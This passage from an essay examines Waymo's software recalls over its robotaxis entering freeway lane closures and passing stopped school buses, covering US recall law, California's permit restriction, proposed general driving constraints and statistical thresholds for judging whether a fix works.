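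Engineers can also make a class too wide. A car that treats every stray cone as a closure will brake and change lanes for no reason. Before designing the correction, engineers can write down five or six other members of the class and some near misses that don't belong to it. They can then check that the correction handles both.

### How recall law applies to driving software

US law on vehicle defects dates from 1966, long before anybody could change a car's behaviour overnight. It defines a defect broadly enough to include a fault in a vehicle's performance, so it covers software that drives badly. A recall usually goes like this:

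1. The company decides that a vehicle or a piece of equipment has a defect related to safety.
2. It reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days. Waymo decided on the June recall on Monday the 8th, and NHTSA dates its report to Friday the 12th.
3. It notifies the owners and fixes the defect free of charge.
4. If it has no remedy yet, it can file the report first and add the remedy later, as Waymo did with the June recall.
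5. If NHTSA doubts that the remedy works, it can open a recall query, which may lead to a new or wider recall.

Once a company has decided that a safety defect exists, the law requires it to report and remedy the defect. Companies often still call the recall "voluntary", meaning that NHTSA didn't order it.

A recall can leave every car on the road, and it may even concern software that no longer runs anywhere. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records a recall that Waymo filed in May 2025 for software it had begun replacing the previous November. The recall over police directing traffic also came after the update. Filing a recall after the fix still matters, because otherwise a company could correct a dangerous fault without telling anyone. When the Austin school district complained about Waymo's cars and school buses, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects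 Investigation, asked the company whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall for it.

Recall law is poorly suited to driving software. With ordinary cars, the hard part of a recall is getting millions of owners to visit a garage, so the share of vehicles repaired is a useful measure of success. Waymo owns its fleet and took only two weeks in June to update every car. A completion rate of 100 per cent confirms that the new software was installed without showing whether it works.

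The other problem is that the company writes the description of its own defect. Waymo's reports on closed lanes in June and on school buses cite no federal safety standard that the cars failed to meet. If a carmaker's brakes violate a federal standard, the standard defines what a correct brake must do. Waymo chose the words "freeway construction zones" itself, and that wording determined how much it had to correct.

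California has a different power, through the permits it issues for driverless cars. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added the freeway restriction to both of Waymo's permits, for commercial deployment and for driverless testing. The DMV could act within days of the latest incidents, without waiting for a remedy, but its authority applies only in California. Waymo's own halt covered the rest of the country, where it had freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo was right to halt service there too, since a car that can't recognise a closed lane in Burlingame is unlikely to recognise one in Phoenix.

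### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users will do. Although this method is separate from the feature, described earlier, that keeps Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, it changed how that feature behaved. The feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

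Waymo told NHTSA that this behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the feature was older. The specification had depended on the old predictions, probably without anybody writing that down. The fifth step of the procedure therefore has to apply to every software release, and to constraints whose own code hasn't changed.

The first known case of a Waymo vehicle illegally passing a stopped school bus was on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The system had prioritized moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for the bus, and the fix removed that priority. But the Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal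 school bus passings in Texas*.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in which the same hazard arose in a second way. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

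The November fix could not have prevented this, because the car had a different reason for moving. The incident is also relevant to the restriction that should come first in the procedure. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when pupils usually get on and off buses. Whatever Waymo did in response, one of its cars was driving past a bus stop on a school morning in January.

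NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), citing the agency's document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025 and that the total is confidential.

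The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents happened after it. Suppose the count covers 8 school weeks before the fix and 24 after it. If the fix did nothing, about 75 per cent of the incidents should fall in the later period. If only 60 per cent do, the weekly rate has halved, and the rate per vehicle has fallen further if the fleet grew. Still, halving the rate is a poor result for a rule as simple as stopping for a school bus, and the later incidents show that the fix didn't remove the hazard.

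Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, which is mildly encouraging. But a citation requires somebody to record the violation and then issue a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that time. The published counts also differ in what they measure. The Austin district documented 19 violations, while Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations related to the fault. A count of how often the cars met a stopped school bus, and how often they passed it, would be much better evidence of whether they have improved than either figure.

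### Are repeated recalls normal?

Waymo presents recalls as a standard part of its safety process, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the school-bus recall in similar terms, saying that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Campus Safety Magazine, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*). Waymo also says that the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. It called the California incidents "largely isolated" and points to its cars' low rate of serious crashes.

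A company that reports a fault before it hurts anyone is doing what the law intends, and critics who treat every recall as a scandal give companies a reason to file fewer recalls. Human drivers don't set a high standard around school buses. In the January incident, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and five other vehicles passed the bus illegally.

Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard". A DMV spokesperson said the reason was that the vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where construction workers are present, and the department said that earlier corrections had not solved the problem.

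On closed lanes, the DMV has the better argument. Waymo has acknowledged 24 incidents over seven months, despite the mitigations in April and the new software in June. The incidents may be rare per mile, but safe driving elsewhere doesn't protect a road worker standing behind the cones. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of safety, because eleven incidents without one can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about one collision per four incidents. A first recall for a hazard can be considered normal, but a second for nearly the same hazard means that the process for checking the first remedy also needs correcting.

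### A patch or a general constraint

The school-bus fix removed one reason for the car to move. A general constraint would cover every reason: *once the car has stopped for a school bus, it must stay stopped until it has positive evidence that the signals are off or the bus has left.* A separate monitor could enforce this, as in the Simplex arrangement, so that no change to the prediction software could override it.

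The specification then has to define how much weight to give a remote assistant's answer. Suppose the car thinks it equally likely that the signals are on or off, and that assistants are wrong 1 per cent of the time. A "No" still leaves a 1 per cent chance that the signals are on. If passing a loading bus is 10,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when that chance is below about 0.01 per cent, so one answer isn't nearly enough. A second "No" from another assistant would bring it close to the limit, but only if their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely when both are looking at the same blurry picture. It would be simpler to wait until the bus leaves.

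Freeways are harder because a car can't just stop when it is unsure. A reasonable constraint might have three parts:

- If there are signs that a lane may be closed, the car treats it as closed until it has evidence that the lane is open.
- If the car is already in such a lane, it slows down enough to stop within the distance it can see, and leaves at the first safe opening.
- It may enter a closed lane only if a police officer or road worker directs it there, or if braking in its own lane would not prevent a collision.

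The last part matters because Waymo's cars apparently entered some closures while avoiding other hazards. A general exception for "avoiding hazards" would allow this again. Limiting the exception to cases where braking would not be enough makes it much narrower.

The two constraints help when the car has detected something with low confidence, or when another part of the software would otherwise keep it driving. They don't help if the car hasn't recognised the bus or the closure at all.

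The two cases are weaker evidence for general constraints than they seem. For school buses, the January incident shows a second cause that the patch didn't address, but it is only one incident. For closed lanes, the public accounts don't show whether the autumn entries had the same causes as the spring ones. If they did, the June correction targeted the right class of failure but didn't work well enough; if not, it was too narrow. Waymo presumably knows which, and publishing the answer would help every other company writing the same rule.

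### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

Engineers who have just spent a month on a correction will be inclined to explain away the first incident after it. A limit on incidents, written beforehand, makes that harder. The limit has to allow for chance, because even a good correction may be followed by an incident or two.

For example, suppose cars wrongly enter 2 in every 100 closures they meet, and the engineers expect new software to reduce this to 2 in 1,000. Over the next 500 closures, they should see about ten entries if the software changes nothing and about one if it works as expected. They could agree to take the cars off freeways at the third entry.

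| What the new software really does | Expected entries in 500 closures | Chance of reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 99.7% |
| Halves the rate | 5 | 88% |
| Reduces it by 90 per cent, as expected | 1 | 8% |

The limit catches a useless correction almost every time and wrongly rejects a good one about once in twelve. A stricter limit of two entries would wrongly reject a good one about a quarter of the time. The engineers should count the closures entered rather than the cars, because seven cars entering the same closure repeat one mistake. They should also restrict driving after a single entry if it nearly kills somebody.

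Waymo may have had such a limit, but its June report doesn't mention one. Its cars had eight incidents by 6 November and were still on freeways on the 9th, when they had three more. Any limit of eight or fewer would have prevented those three if Waymo had counted the first eight promptly.

Nobody outside Waymo can tell how much the June correction helped. Waymo's cars entered closures 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rates look similar, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and the published accounts don't include how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they met. If they met five times as many closures in the autumn, the software had become much better at avoiding them. The comparison would be possible if each recall report also included the number of closures met and the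 number entered.

The same numbers would make California's conditions clearer. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems. The department has given no timetable, and the published conditions don't define "reliably". If the standard were fewer than 2 wrong entries in 1,000 closures, with 95 per cent confidence, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 1,500 closures without entering one.

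Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can collect this evidence without putting road workers at much risk. A hundred test cars that each passed two closures a night would reach 1,500 passes in eight nights. The closures would have to vary, because repeated passes of the same few work zones would mostly show that the cars had learned to avoid those. Some should have missing cones, covered signs or a police car in place of a barrier, and Waymo's engineers shouldn't know beforehand which ones.
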